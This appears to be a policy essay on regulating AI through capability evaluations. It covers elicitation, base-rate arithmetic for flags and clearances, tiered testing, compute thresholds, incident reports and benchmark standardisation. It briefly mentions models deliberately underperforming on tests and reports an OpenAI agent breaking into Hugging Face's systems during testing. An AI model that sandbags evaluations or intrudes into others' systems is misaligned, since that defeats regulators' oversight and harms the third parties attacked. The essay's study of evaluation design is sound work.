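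A successful test result can also mislead, because the model may have memorised the answers or the scoring program may accept work that achieves nothing. Regulators can deal with these problems more easily than with misleading failures, because a success leaves a concrete result to check and a failure leaves much less. For example, an expert can run the model's attack again on a fresh system to see whether it works.

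HonestCyberEval shows a model the section of code that contains a security flaw, whereas a real attacker would have to find it. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, point out that a model that clearly fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in the real world. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because the test removes part of the difficulty. Easy tests are therefore better for ruling out a capability, provided the model is really trying, and realistic tests are better for showing that it exists.

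The most capable models now pass many of the easy tests. Anthropic (2026) described the result as a "zone of ambiguity" when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that links its safeguards to its models' capabilities. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It decided to apply the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty.

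### A worked case

Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 20 are above a capability threshold. The test catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 80. Now suppose weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 50% and leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has good estimates for a real test.

| | 80% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
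| Models flagged | 24 | 18 |
| Flagged models really above the threshold | 16 (67%) | 10 (56%) |
| Models cleared | 76 | 82 |
| Cleared models really above the threshold | 4 (5%) | 10 (12%) |

Weak elicitation more than doubles the risk that a cleared model is above the threshold, but it has less effect on the reliability of a flag. It would probably also reduce false alarms, because models just below the threshold would score lower too. If false alarms fell from eight to five, in proportion to detections, a flagged model would still have a 67% chance of being above the threshold. The risk among cleared models would stay at about 12%.

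What the regulator should do with these percentages depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is above the threshold, $C$ the cost of applying a measure to a model that does not need it, and $L$ the harm that the measure would prevent if the model does. On average the measure is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}.$$

The burden of an extra examination might be a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent, so examining a model is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of being above the threshold. In the example with 80% detection, that includes cleared models, which have a 5% chance. If wrongly withdrawing a model did four times as much harm as a correct withdrawal would prevent, withdrawal would be justified only when the chance exceeded 80%, and a flagged model has a 67% chance. The test therefore changes the right decision only for measures whose break-even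 point lies between 5% and 67%. With weak elicitation, this range shrinks to between 12% and 56%.

This calculation is harder to apply to fines, because most people would object to punishing eight innocent developers in order to punish 16 guilty ones, whatever the average benefit.

Manheim is right that a poor test contains information, but a regulator that overestimates the test's accuracy can do worse than it would with no test. In the example above, suppose a safeguard is worthwhile for any model with more than a 5% chance of being above the threshold. Without a test, every model has a 20% chance, so the regulator requires the safeguard for all of them. With the weak test, it should still require the safeguard for cleared models, since their chance is 12%. But if it wrongly believes that the test catches 95% of models above the threshold, it will put their chance at 1.4% and let all 82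 cleared models go without the safeguard, including ten that need it.

Clearing models also becomes less reliable as AI improves. If 50 of the 100 models are above the threshold and the test still catches 80% of them, ten of the 55 models it clears (18%) are above the threshold. Flags become more reliable, with 40 of 45 correct. A regulator could therefore be justified in clearing models with a test one year but not two years later, even if the test worked exactly as well as before.

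### Match the proof to the consequence

These calculations support using rough tests to decide which models need a closer look, and asking for better evidence before punishing a developer or lifting a safeguard. Mougan and colleagues develop a version of this approach for EU law, which requires measures to be suitable for their purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not excessive for what they achieve. Several of them work for the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

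They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. For cyberattacks, a regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval. If a model did well, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is closer to experts' working conditions, or CyberGym, which covers many more security flaws and appears to cost the most. Testing would continue until the evaluators were confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

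Mougan and colleagues discuss how much testing to demand, not which penalties should follow. Other work supports extending the argument to penalties. Casper and colleagues would postpone substantive rules but not process rules, and Mukundan and colleagues would let an institution rely on a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends that policymakers supplement capability thresholds with evidence about behaviour and governance, and not treat passing a threshold test as complete assurance.

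A tiered system can fail at its first step. In the worked case, the first test cleared four models above the threshold, and a better second test would not catch them if the regulator used it only on flagged models. The first test should therefore catch nearly all models above the threshold, even if it raises many false alarms. If a more sensitive version caught 95% of these models and wrongly flagged 40% of the rest, it would clear 49 models, of which only one, or 2%, would be above the threshold. However, 51 models would need the expensive second test instead of 24.

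Developers could reasonably object that closer scrutiny can harm them. A month's delay can matter a great deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks, and customers may avoid a model that the government has singled out. Mougan and colleagues also admit that there is no settled method for weighing the information from a test against its burden, so a regulator would have a lot of discretion.

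The more serious difficulty is that validation takes time. If only a validated test can justify a strong measure, and each study's evidence arrives after the model has been replaced, the regulator may never get beyond the first tier. Some dangers also call for strong action on thin evidence, as the US government seems to have believed when it asked companies to pause their work on encryption. When its own results were ambiguous, Anthropic kept the safeguards on until it had better evidence. That approach works when safeguards are not too burdensome, as Anthropic says these were, but it would be much harder to defend for a measure that kept a useful model off the market indefinitely.

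### Rely less on capability tests

Some measures, such as the number of operations used to train a model, don't depend on elicitation, so a model cannot lower them by deliberately underperforming. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds as practical for this reason, at least until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. They accept that compute is a poor guide to risk. But if a rule only requires developers to register large models, including the wrong ones creates only some unnecessary paperwork.

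A compute threshold can also miss models that should be covered, which is a bigger problem. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this count includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do as well as how much compute they used, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

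David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of leading frontier models. Anthropic's figures suggest that the gap is less than tenfold for most of its recent models. His worry about small companies is fair, but lawmakers could address it with an exemption based on revenue or research spending.

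Pretraining loss has a similar weakness. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much AI development is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems.

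Incident reports have the advantage of describing real events. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a public reporting framework after finding six new incidents of its own. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, who welcomed such efforts but said they depended on companies' goodwill. Even a legal duty to report would not help with incidents that a company has failed to notice. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face contained the attack five days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

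A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. If each launch carried the same independent risk, nine successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A regulator who waits for incidents therefore won't learn about the risk of a rare disaster until one happens.

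Auditors could instead examine how a developer trains, monitors and releases its models, as Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators do. But good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In its October study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

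The independence of testers is a further problem. Curi reports that critics have attacked METR for its ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about dangerous AI. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. People who know enough to audit these developers often have friends, relatives or former colleagues there.

None of these substitutes removes the need for good tests. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran a biology test and applied safeguards when the score was high. But the auditor can't judge whether the procedure protects anyone without knowing whether the test would detect a dangerous model.

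### Whether standards would freeze the science

Even people who want better tests may worry about standardising them too early. *BenCSSmark* (2026), a proposal for benchmarks in the social sciences, acknowledges that standard measures tend to narrow what researchers regard as relevant. Developers may then improve the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Abdu and Jacobs add that powerful companies sometimes push for complicated standards because such standards raise costs for new competitors.

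AI tests also become outdated quickly. Esposito and Zhang point to SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models outscored people within 18 months. If a law had made it the official test of language ability, every later model would have passed, and the regulator would have learned almost nothing from the scores. The EU's fixed emissions test lost much of its value in a similar way.

A regulator can avoid much of this by standardising the procedure and changing the questions. The rules could set out what a validation file must contain without prescribing the questions. Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of questions that evaluators keep renewing under published procedures. They argue that publishing the procedure makes a benchmark more valid, but revealing the questions makes it less valid.

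Token budgets show why the wording of such a rule matters. A standard that fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens would already be badly out of date for the best cybersecurity agents, while one that required evaluators to raise it until the score stopped rising would have lasted better. AISI is working on something like this, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". The drawback is the cost of computing, which the evaluator cannot know in advance.

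Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023, wants CAISI to publish a set of standard evaluations alongside the classified ones. He cites FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption products, as a model. NIST has run a programme to validate products against it since 1995, and federal purchasing created a market for those that passed. Taylor suggests that agencies buying AI systems could ask for similar evidence. He answers the objection that public tests help adversaries by arguing that encryption methods are public and that people trust them partly for that reason.

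The comparison supports publishing procedures better than it supports publishing questions, because a good cipher, unlike a test question, loses nothing by being public.

When evaluators change a test's questions, the new set may be harder than the old one, so a fall in scores does not necessarily mean that models have become worse. Evaluators can adjust for this by repeating some secret questions in each new set, much as examination boards do, but those questions may leak. Good replacement questions also become more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write problems that the best models fail.

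Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to spend too little on this work. If a company captures a share $\alpha$ of the public value of a better benchmark, it stops investing once another dollar would produce only $1/\alpha$ dollars of that value. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, it would turn down improvements worth up to five times their cost. They therefore want governments to help pay for test questions as well as write the rules.
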